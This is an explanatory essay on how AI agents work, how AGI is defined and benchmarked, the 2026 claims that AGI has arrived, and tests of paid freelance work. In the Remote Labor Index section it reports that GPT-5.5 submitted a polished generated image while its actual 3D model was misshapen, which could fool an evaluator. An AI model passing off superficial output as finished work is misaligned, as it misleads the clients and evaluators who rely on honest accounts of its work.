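# How close AI agents are to general intelligence, and what reliability, cost and memory mean for their adoption

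## What AI agents are and what "general intelligence" means

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model uses software tools to work towards a goal over many steps. A language model is a program that developers train on an enormous amount of writing to predict what comes next, and it can then answer questions, write code or draft a letter. A simple chatbot stops once it has answered, but an agent can look something up, change a file, check whether the change worked and try again, so people can give it a whole job.

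Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system that matches people across a broad range of mental tasks. Researchers and companies disagree about where the line falls. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a Scientific American article from September 2026, Musser traces how the term's meaning has shifted, so far that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, could suggest that its newest model might already qualify while other researchers pointed to basic abilities that such models lack. Whether an agent counts as AGI is a separate question from what it can do for an accounts department, but both depend on how the agent works.

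### One agent and one invoice

Suppose a clerk uses an agent to reconcile an invoice, which means checking a supplier's bill against what the firm ordered and what arrived. The firm ordered 40 chairs at £110 each. The supplier has billed for all 40, £4,400 in total, but the warehouse's delivery note records only 38. The clerk types a request to check the invoice, approve it if everything agrees, and draft an email to the supplier if it doesn't.

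The request goes into the model's context window, which is the text the model can take into account at one time. The window also holds standing instructions and a list describing the tools the model can use, such as tools to open a document, search the order database or save a draft email. Software splits all of this into tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. The model also writes its output in tokens, and companies that sell access to models charge by the token.

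The model then writes a short piece of text naming a tool and what to do with it, here "open the invoice". The text has no effect until separate software called the harness (also called a scaffold) reads it, opens the file and adds the contents to the end of the context window. The harness also supplies the tools, the instructions, any stored notes and the limits on what the agent may do.

The model runs again on the longer text and this time picks the order database. The harness runs the search and adds the result. On the next pass, the model picks the delivery note. With all three documents in the context window, the model can find the discrepancy of two chairs, or £220. It writes an email to the supplier, and the harness saves the draft. On the last pass, the model writes a message to the clerk instead of requesting another tool, which ends the loop. The loop would also have ended if the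 agent had reached a maximum number of steps, which developers often set to keep control of an agent that is making no progress.

*Building effective agents*, a guide for developers that the AI company Anthropic first published in December 2024, says that agents are usually "just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. The guide uses "agent" only for systems in which the model decides what to do next, and calls a system a "workflow" if programmers have fixed the steps in advance. A workflow for invoices might read the total, look up the order, compare the two numbers and approve the payment if they match. It would be cheap and predictable, but if a delivery arrived two chairs short, it would still approve payment for the full order unless a programmer had included a step to check the delivery note.

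The agent could go and look, but each extra step adds to the cost because the model has to run again over a longer text. Mistakes can also carry over into later steps. If the model misreads 38 as 40 on the delivery note, it will approve the payment, and every step after the misreading will look sensible. Anthropic warns about higher costs and compounding errors, and advises developers to choose the simplest design that does the job, which may not be an agent.

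Much of an agent's success comes from the harness. When Anthropic's engineers built a programming agent, it kept making mistakes with file locations once it had moved out of the main folder, because one of its tools accepted locations relative to the current folder. The engineers left the model unchanged but made the tool require the full location every time, and the mistakes stopped.

This makes test results hard to interpret. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), recommends testing the whole system, including its tools, because developers often don't disclose the parts and outsiders may not be able to separate them. The researchers acknowledge that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the harness around it. A test of historical knowledge that allows web searches, for example, becomes a test of searching. An agent's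 score therefore means little without the name of the model and a description of the harness.

### Where the term AGI came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. He argued that fully automated military production would make arms races far more dangerous. By the phrase, he meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and that could serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. They had to be able to replace people in work such as running a mine or planning a battle, but they did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

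The term spread by another route. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI". He thought the title too controversial and asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so", while Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date it to 2001 and add that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. They quote the book's description of AGI, which included learning to solve problems that the systems did not know about when their makers created them.

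So the term had two meanings almost from the start. Gubrud's was about whether a machine could take over the work, and the book's was also about whether it could learn things nobody had prepared it for.

More recently, Musser writes, many people have used "AGI" to mean superhuman AI, which confuses the breadth of a system's abilities with their level. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic, but its abilities are narrow. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that the first large language models were general, though barely articulate.

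### Three kinds of threshold

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts published definitions of AGI into five families by what each counts as an achievement, plus a position that rejects a yes-or-no answer. For agents, the debate is mostly about human mental abilities, learning unfamiliar tasks, and paid work.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines general intelligence as having the mental abilities of a well-educated adult. Its list of ten abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on ability tests. The abilities include reading and writing, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory and the storage of new long-term memories. Each counts for a tenth of the total score, and only a full score qualifies as AGI. A system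 therefore cannot make up for a bad memory with encyclopaedic knowledge, because knowledge adds at most a tenth of the total.

Burnell and colleagues also list ten faculties, but their list differs and includes attention and social cognition. They propose reporting a result for each faculty instead of a single total. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks as the AI system, under the same conditions and with the same tools, and researchers would calculate the share of those people the system beats on each faculty. People use "human-level" to mean both beating the median person on all ten faculties and reaching the 99th percentile on all ten, which is far harder.

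*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to the whole approach, arguing that human cognition is not very general either and that a focus on mental tasks leaves out physical ones such as walking. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skill on purpose, because they want to measure only the mind. The limits of human cognition are a reason to avoid the word "general", but a weaker reason to avoid comparing AI with humans, since people designed most office jobs for other people.

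The learning threshold goes back to Chollet (2019), who argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a particular task, however great, does not show intelligence. A person who plays chess well must have learned the game, and could presumably have learned many other things. A strong chess program's skill may have come from its programmers, so it isn't evidence that the program can learn other things. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, Chollet wrote, developers can give a system any level of skill they like.

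He therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over a stated range of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system knew beforehand (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience) and how much the new tasks differed from those it had already met (the generalization difficulty). If two systems become equally good at a new game, the one that started with less knowledge relevant to the game and needed less practice is more intelligent.

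*ARC-AGI Series*, a page from ARC Prize, which runs tests based on Chollet's principle, turns this into a threshold by defining AGI as a system that learns as efficiently as humans. The puzzles leave out English and other cultural knowledge and rely on ideas that people have at birth or learn very early, so that neither humans nor AI systems start with an advantage. ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), repeats the condition that nobody explicitly designed or trained the system for the problems it is given.

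Other definitions of general intelligence instead set a threshold based on work. ARC Prize cites one popular version, "a system that can automate the majority of economically valuable work", and OpenAI's own definition is similar. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses AGI more narrowly as shorthand for systems capable of automating most cognitive labour, which excludes manual work. AISI also points out that such systems could exist for a considerable time before widespread automation happened. A work threshold can therefore refer either to what systems could do or to what they are actually doing.

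ARC Prize accepts automation as a useful goal but rejects it as a measure of intelligence, for Chollet's reason that developers can raise a system's skill with more training data or built-in knowledge without making it more intelligent. An employer may not care where the skill came from. Chollet accepts task performance as the right measure when people only want the system to handle the task as specified.

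An agent could meet the work threshold for AGI and still fall far short of the learning threshold. Suppose a developer gathers records from thousands of workplaces and trains an agent on one occupation after another until it can do most paid work. It handles the chair invoice without trouble. Then someone gives it a small puzzle game with no instructions, unlike anything in its training. Most people work out the game in ten minutes, but the agent needs several thousand attempts.

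A system could also match a well-educated adult and still fall short of the work threshold, because one educated person could not do most of the jobs in an economy without further training. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their target as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI" and say that their measure does not directly predict automation.

Aguilera Briones tried something similar with a real disputed claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim could be confirmed under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on psychological testing or skill acquisition. Economic definitions couldn't settle it without evidence that AI was replacing labour. He chose and scored the definitions by himself, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual results may not hold for newer systems. The split between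 the definitions doesn't depend on those results, because the definitions measure different things.

### Four questions about the same task

The accounts department cannot decide from any of these thresholds whether to hand over its invoices to an agent. Burnell and colleagues likewise say that their own tests cannot replace trials of a system on the actual work. The department has four questions to ask, which people often confuse: can the agent do the task once, does it do so dependably, is it worth the price, and do firms use it?

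One good run on the chair invoice shows only that the agent can do the task. The department has thousands of invoices, some badly scanned or in another currency, and Burnell and colleagues note that a system can give wildly different results when it repeats the same task. If the agent gets 95 of every 100 invoices right but nothing marks the five it got wrong, somebody has to check all 100, and AISI observes that AI systems are often confidently wrong. Reliability, as distinct from average success rate, covers how consistently, robustly and predictably an agent succeeds, and how bad its failures are.

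The cost of a completed task is the total spending on runs, retries and checking, divided by the number of acceptable results. An agent that costs pennies to run can therefore still be expensive if a clerk must reread every document it handles.

AISI describes a lag between a technology and its adoption, so good answers to the other three questions won't automatically lead firms to use agents. Firms can also start using agents before those answers are perfect. Anthropic notes that programmers can check much of an agent's code with automated tests, and where mistakes are that easy to catch, a firm can get value from an agent that makes quite a few of them.

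Memory, meaning what an agent can carry from one task to the next, affects all four answers. Suppose the clerk explains that this supplier always delivers in two vans and the missing chairs will come on Thursday. Unless the harness saves that as a note and puts it back into the context window next time, the agent will start on the supplier's next invoice without it. Such notes don't change the model itself, and some experts AISI interviewed thought AGI would require models that keep learning from experience after release.

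## How agents score on tests of human-level cognition

In the best-known attempt to score AI against the human mind, the largest gap was also in memory. Hendrycks and colleagues graded OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) on the ten abilities in their definition of AGI, and both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

### A score out of 100

Psychologists measure mental abilities with batteries of short tasks, each designed to isolate one skill. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted those batteries for AI. They gave each of the ten abilities ten points and divided those points among narrower abilities. Long-term memory storage, for instance, has four points for linking pieces of information (such as a user and the preferences she stated last week), three for recalling the gist of a story or event, and three for recalling something exactly.

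In October 2025 they published these scores:

| Ability | A task of the kind it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in probability or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
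| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, or answer a question without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Tell whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
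| Speed | Pick the larger of two numbers quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 did best at reading, writing and mathematics, where developers have vast amounts of training data. It scored zero for memory storage because the model itself does not change after training, whatever its users tell it. It also earned none of the four points for avoiding invented facts.

These profiles are out of date. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and none for a 2026 model. Anyone can grade a newer model, because the definition describes tasks rather than listing fixed questions. That makes it harder for a company to raise its score by training a model on the questions, but it also means two graders can reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is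 reasonable.

The score rose from 27 to 57 in about two and a half years, and a third of that gain came from sight and hearing, on which GPT-4 had scored nothing. A developer can add those abilities to a model only once, and the remaining points are of a different kind, so the past rise is a poor guide to future gains.

Khoja and Hiscott (2025) went through the gaps one by one in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*. Adam Khoja, who helped write the definition, expected ordinary engineering to deal with nearly all of them, including the visual ones. But he thought memory storage needed a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced the first "reasoning" models in 2024, which work through a problem at length before they answer. He gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. When he shared the essay again later,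 he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. His 95% threshold is lower than the definition's 100%, so a model with full marks everywhere else could pass it while missing almost half the points for memory storage.

### What the equal weights hide

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten abilities equally to reward breadth, and they concede that other weightings would be reasonable. GPT-5 scores zero on memory storage, so leaving that ability out gives it 57 points out of 90, or 63%, while counting it twice gives 57 out of 110, or 52%. The model's apparent distance from AGI therefore changes by eleven percentage points depending on the weighting, and the test results don't determine which weighting is right.

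The choice of weights doesn't change which systems pass, because passing requires full marks. The total score can therefore show whether a system passes, but it is a poor measure of how far a system is from passing.

The weights look odder within the ten abilities. Planning is worth one point, the same as moving a pointer fluently, which a grader might test by asking the system to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. The abilities also overlap, so one weakness can lower a system's score in two places. Khoja and Hiscott note that the top models scored between 15 and 40 points higher on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test made of visual patterns, when they received the patterns as text instead of images. GPT-5 may therefore have lost some of its reasoning points because it processes images poorly.

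Hendrycks and colleagues give their own example of a misleading total. A system could score 90% overall but zero on memory storage, and would then have a form of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part, which a total describes badly, so they ask people to publish the whole profile of scores as well.

The phrase "well-educated adult" is also a problem, because full marks represent someone who has mastered every skill on the list. Hendrycks and colleagues say this is not the same as having a college degree. Many graduates would presumably lose points on calculus or on folding shapes in their heads, so a system that scores below 100 could still be ahead of many educated people.

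The score does not directly predict job automation because it leaves out the specialised know-how that particular jobs require. Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that economic value does not imply intelligence. They cite reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as an AI that could generate $100 billion in profit, and note that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

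### DeepMind's levels and profiles

Google DeepMind has published two frameworks, which compare AI with different groups of people. *Levels of AGI*, from 2023, grades systems on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can perform. It compares them with adults who already have the skill in question. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, and an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile.

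The 2026 framework from Burnell and colleagues instead compares AI systems with a representative sample of adults with a secondary education. This sets a lower bar for specialised skills, since a system can beat the median adult at statistics and still be worse than nearly every statistician. It also gives a fairer picture of ordinary human ability. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks, including the ten-ability score, for lacking robust comparisons with people and not covering the full breadth of human cognition.

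Eight of their ten faculties are basic ones, such as perception, reasoning and metacognition (what a system knows about its own thinking). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require a system to combine the basic ones. Burnell and colleagues want researchers to measure speed, but they leave it off the list because they think it depends too much on hardware and network connections to count as a mental faculty. The ten-ability score does include speed, which accounts for 7 of the 43 points that GPT-5 lost.

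Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol that would keep the test questions private so that developers couldn't train on them, have an independent party audit the results, and vary the task format in case a system was good only at one, such as multiple choice. Nobody can yet run the full protocol because, they report, there are large gaps in the available tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. The three profiles in their paper describe hypothetical systems.

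The two groups also disagree about workarounds. Agents often make up for their lack of long-term memory by keeping everything relevant in a very large context window. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and say it creates a brittle illusion of generality. Burnell and colleagues assess what a system accomplishes and are neutral about how it does so. An agent that kept excellent notes could do well on memory by their rules, while Hendrycks and colleagues would want to know what the agent had learned without the notes. In 2026, whether workarounds were allowed made a difference of 37 percentage points on a well-known test.

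### Games without instructions

ARC Prize launched that test, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It puts an agent into a simple turn-based puzzle game it has not seen before, with no instructions. The agent has to try things, work out what each action does and guess what counts as winning. It then has to plan how to win, and change the plan when something unexpected happens.

To set a human standard, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. An agent's score depends on whether it finishes and how few actions it needs. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but that claim describes people as a group, since the baseline excludes anyone who failed to complete the level.

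At launch, the best model scored 0.50%, including a later rescoring by ARC Prize. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for the next models, 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of the two models playing, along with the reasoning they produced, to see where they went wrong. In one common failure, a model correctly identified the effect of a single action but drew the wrong conclusion from it about how the whole game worked. Models also abandoned correct ideas or held on to wrong ones.

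OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two best scores for it on the same set of semi-private games, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

### One model, two harnesses

Models such as Astra reason at length before choosing an action, and OpenAI doesn't show most of that reasoning to outsiders. ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, doesn't carry the reasoning over to the next request, so the model can keep only the notes it writes down.

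The second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation grows too long, it condenses the earlier part (compaction).

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company was puzzled in July when GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did badly at the games. Sol's scores tripled after engineers switched on retained reasoning and compaction. In one game, no leading model on the leaderboard had solved more than the first level, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

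Astra's score depended more on the harness than on reasoning effort, a setting developers use to control how much a model reasons before acting. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% at the maximum setting and 17.5% at the low setting. In the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including "none". The adapter runs were also cheaper, with the 99.9% run costing $18,817 and the 62.7% Standard run costing $26,098. When Astra solved the same game at the same setting in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in the adapter.

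OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with the higher figure, 99.9%, and the claim that Astra "saturates" the test. Many people then compared that figure with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two numbers come from different harnesses, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. In a like-for-like comparison, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still an eightfold increase.

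The 99.9% score is real, because neither of the adapter's two features gives Astra any information about the games. They let it keep its earlier thoughts from one move to the next, as the human players did, so in that respect the adapter is closer to the conditions under which people took the test. Most of Astra's failures in the Standard harness therefore seem to come from not writing down the right things, since the same model could solve nearly all of the games when it didn't have to choose what to write down.

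ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness anyway, partly because the harness allows a fair comparison between companies and partly because ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes. That seems reasonable for an agent that will have to hand over its work or return to it next week, but it is a strange requirement in the middle of a puzzle. Neither result is much evidence about long-term memory, because even the adapter's 99.9% reflects what Astra retained while playing, not whether it would remember the game a month later.

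### What the games leave out

Astra also played efficiently. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. Instead, it found that the leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or, once they have grasped the rules, to play about as efficiently as people do.

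Astra's notes from the Standard harness give some idea of how it managed this. It invented a kind of algebraic shorthand for each game. One short line recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. In another trial, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' movements. ARC Prize treats that trial separately because the human players had no such tools.

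ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra's action counts are strong evidence about efficiency, at least for this kind of skill. But they cover only practice inside the game and leave out whatever Astra learned about puzzle games in training. Chollet's measure also accounts for earlier knowledge and practice.

Competence at "any skill" is further off. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and they always respond to the same action in the same way, which suppliers do not. ARC Prize says that Astra meets the standard it set for interactive learning, but it warned at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it writes of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

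The games would also add little to the ten-ability score, in which Hendrycks and colleagues count the ARC tests under on-the-spot reasoning. GPT-5 scored seven out of ten there. If Astra's results earned it all ten, and everything else stayed as it was in 2025, the total would rise from 57 to 60. Astra has surely improved in other ways too, but the calculation shows how a model can go from under 1% to nearly 100% on one respected test of general intelligence while its score on another barely changes.

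According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, and the gains it reported over GPT-6 Astra were on tests of professional work. Those gains don't show how the new model would score on ARC-AGI-3.

### The claim that AGI has arrived

*'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing for Astra with those words. His longer remarks were more guarded. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler) relays an account in which he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". In an interview, he went further: "For me personally, I do think we're there." On 6 September, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived".

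*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) includes the interview remark. It was published by the AGI Society, a scholarly society with its own conference and journal on the subject. The Society notes that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Brockman was giving his personal sense that an "era" had begun, rather than reporting that Astra had passed a test. The Society found no generally accepted test for AGI, so no test result could have refuted him.

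In a February 2026 comment for *Nature*, the academics Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks had already made a better argument for the same conclusion, that current AI has general intelligence. We credit people with general intelligence although nobody is perfect or able to do everything, so they reasoned that it would be inconsistent to demand more of a machine.

This argument is strong against a threshold of 100%, which many educated adults would probably fail to reach. Astra has strengthened it. In March, a sceptic could cite scores below 1% on unfamiliar games as evidence that language models were good only at things resembling their training data. By September, a model was finishing those games in fewer moves than the typical person who completed them.

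One objection to the *Nature* argument is that a zero for memory storage isn't an ordinary human imperfection. Graduates forget their calculus, but they remember what their manager said on Monday. Supporters of the argument can answer that people with severe amnesia are still intelligent, as I.Q. tests and conversation can show, even though they can't form new memories. That answer is good if "general intelligence" means what a mind can do with the material in front of it, but weaker if the term includes learning over time, as it did in the book that made it popular. Under either definition, an employer would still have to explain the same thing to the agent every day.

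Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, made a different objection in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*. He said he would "eat [his] hat" if there weren't trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. He may well be right, but this was a prediction, and he was disputing the claim that Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. The *Nature* argument doesn't depend on so strong a claim. Generally intelligent people also have a few silly failures, so a machine's would have to be numerous or serious to be strong evidence against its general intelligence.

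Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that OpenAI's own definitions expose serious flaws in the claims. This criticism is harder to answer, because OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and no puzzle game can show that a system does that. The AGI Society's list of results for Astra includes OpenAI's own figure of 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments. Nobody can tell from that figure whether Astra outperforms human professionals without knowing how they would score.

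The Society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations for fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an unreleased and more capable model produced the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and check it. If the proof is correct, it is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but weaker evidence about Astra, the system that people were calling AGI. The Society's table has only evidence from earlier GPT models for some older tests, including Turing's proposal that a machine should converse as a human would.

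Critics of the claim have also been inconsistent. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, replied to Huang that he had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus then cited a test he had devised with Miles Brundage, in which success at eight out of ten very different tasks would be strong evidence of generality. But he also co-authored the ten-ability definition. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester, which thinks AGI is here in a weak form, accuses him of moving the goalposts and says that several of the ten tasks in his test look more like tests of superintelligence. Forrester has a point about the tasks. However, Hendrycks, Marcus and their colleagues had published no score for any 2026 model as of August, so the complaint about moved goalposts doesn't show that Astra had met the original standard.

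## How much paid work agents can complete

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous" systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This definition is closer to an employer's concerns than tests of mental ability are. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser phrase, "generally smarter than humans", which would again call for tests of mental ability. Before anyone can test the charter's definition, they have to decide what several of its words mean.

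"Economically valuable work" could include nursing and bricklaying, or only work done at a computer. The best-known tests cover only computer work, so even an agent with a perfect score would be untested on much of the work in the economy.

Whether an agent can do most paid work can depend on whether work is measured in tasks, hours or wages. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) includes 240 freelance projects worth about $144,000 in total. The median price was $200, but some projects cost more than $10,000. An agent that completed only the cheaper half of the projects would earn at most $24,000, a sixth of the money.

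An expert in the same job, a paying client or a piece of software could judge whether an AI system outperforms people. In October 2025, two research groups published tests of paid work that used different ways of judging it. The best AI system matched or beat professionals nearly half the time on one test, while the best agent on the other completed 2.5% of the projects.

### GDPval

To choose occupations for *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Within each sector, they picked the occupations with the highest total wages, provided that at least 60% of the occupation's tasks were digital. They used GPT-4o to decide which tasks were digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn a total of about $3 trillion a year.

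Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often some reference files, and the professional's own finished product, such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or design file. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. The AI system received the request and any reference files. The request gave details such as where to find particular data and how to format the result.

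Other experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled work from the AI and the professional and chose the better one. They graded 220 of the 1,320 tasks this way, with nine comparisons per task for each model, and each comparison took over an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as or better than the professional's. It did especially well on appearance, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. These results are for 2025 models and are a poor guide to how current ones would score.

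Two expert graders judging the same comparison gave the same verdict 71% of the time, so part of the score reflects taste. Disagreement tends to pull scores towards 50%, which is about what every model would get if graders chose at random.

Work that loses a comparison can still be useful. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review GPT-5's losses, the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were worse, including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", a category for failures such as insulting a customer or giving the wrong diagnosis.

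The bigger weakness is that the requests were so detailed, since few managers write down everything a job needs. In a separate experiment, the team cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, removing hints about where to look and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index comes from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI. Hendrycks and Khoja worked on both the index and the ten-ability definition of AGI.

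The researchers bought most of the projects from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, as samples of their past work. After discarding unsuitable ones, they kept 240 projects in 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours, and some more than 100.

The agent gets the client's brief, the input files and a list of file formats that the evaluators can open. In one project, the only input file is a recorded voiceover, and the client wants a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company to go with it. Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. The "automation rate" is the percentage of projects in which the agent's work passes.

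An agent called Manus had the highest rate in October 2025, at 2.5%, or about six projects. Those projects were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value. Some failures were crude, such as eight-second videos when the client had wanted eight minutes, and a house that changed appearance from one view to the next. Nearly 18% of the deliverables had corrupted files. The successes included sound effects for a retro video game, logos and written reports.

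By July 2026 the best rate had risen to 15.8%, or about 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved this rate, while Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5. All three models are older than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI claims is at the forefront of professional work and computer use.

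Both the models and the harness improved during this sixfold rise, which took less than a year. Each agent now had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised its work as a demanding client would. The first agent revised until the critic was satisfied or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved results, but didn't publish how much of the rise came from the harness. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project while the other two had $50, although its tokens cost more.

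The results also depend on who or what grades the work. People grade the projects by hand, which is slow, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models. When the Center tried the judge on newer models, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people had passed 6.3%.

One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how an evaluator can be misled. The client wanted a bathroom redesign with realistic pictures rendered from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. An evaluator who looked only at the picture would have been impressed. Catching the fake required opening the 3D file in the right program and inspecting it, a kind of task agents are still bad at.

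### Why the two results are so far apart

In 2025, GPT-5 had a 39.0% win rate on GDPval and completed 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index projects. The gap between the two benchmarks' results is therefore not simply due to one group having tested better models.

Much of the difference between the GDPval and freelance results probably comes from the kind of work. A GDPval task usually ends in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, and language models are good at producing their contents. The freelance projects include a lot of video, sound and 3D design. Mazeika and colleagues found that agents often couldn't check such work for themselves. Testing a video game, for example, requires playing it, which is harder for a model than rereading a memo.

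The amount of guidance differs too. A GDPval request could tell the AI system how to approach the problem. A freelance brief gives a professional enough information to do the job, but they have to work out the steps. The freelance projects are also longer on average. Length alone is a poor explanation, though, because the newer agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer.

The two benchmarks also set different standards. On GDPval, flawed work can still win if the grader prefers it to the professional's version. On the Remote Labor Index, the work must be at least as good as what a professional had finished for a client, and a client must be willing to accept it. Evaluators agreed on whether work met this standard 94% of the time in 2025, compared with 71% agreement on GDPval, but agreement is easier when nearly all the work fails. Mazeika and colleagues expected it to drop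 as agents produced more complex work.

Mazeika and colleagues take GDPval as evidence that AI could help professionals who review its output (augmentation), not that it could complete whole projects without them (automation). They seem right that the two scores measure different things, but the lower score isn't always the more informative one. Animation and 3D modelling matter a great deal on a freelance marketplace but hardly at all in an accounts department, whose manager would learn more from GDPval. Neither score measures the share of all paid work that AI can do.

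The Remote Labor Index tests the "highly autonomous" part of OpenAI's definition better than GDPval does, and its 15.8% result is far below "most". GDPval covers occupations with a much larger total wage bill, but someone had already specified its tasks in detail.

### Partial credit for computer work

Both tests score each piece of work as a whole, so an agent that completes most of it but makes one serious mistake can receive no credit. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests how well agents use ordinary computer programs and websites, also measures how much of each task they complete.

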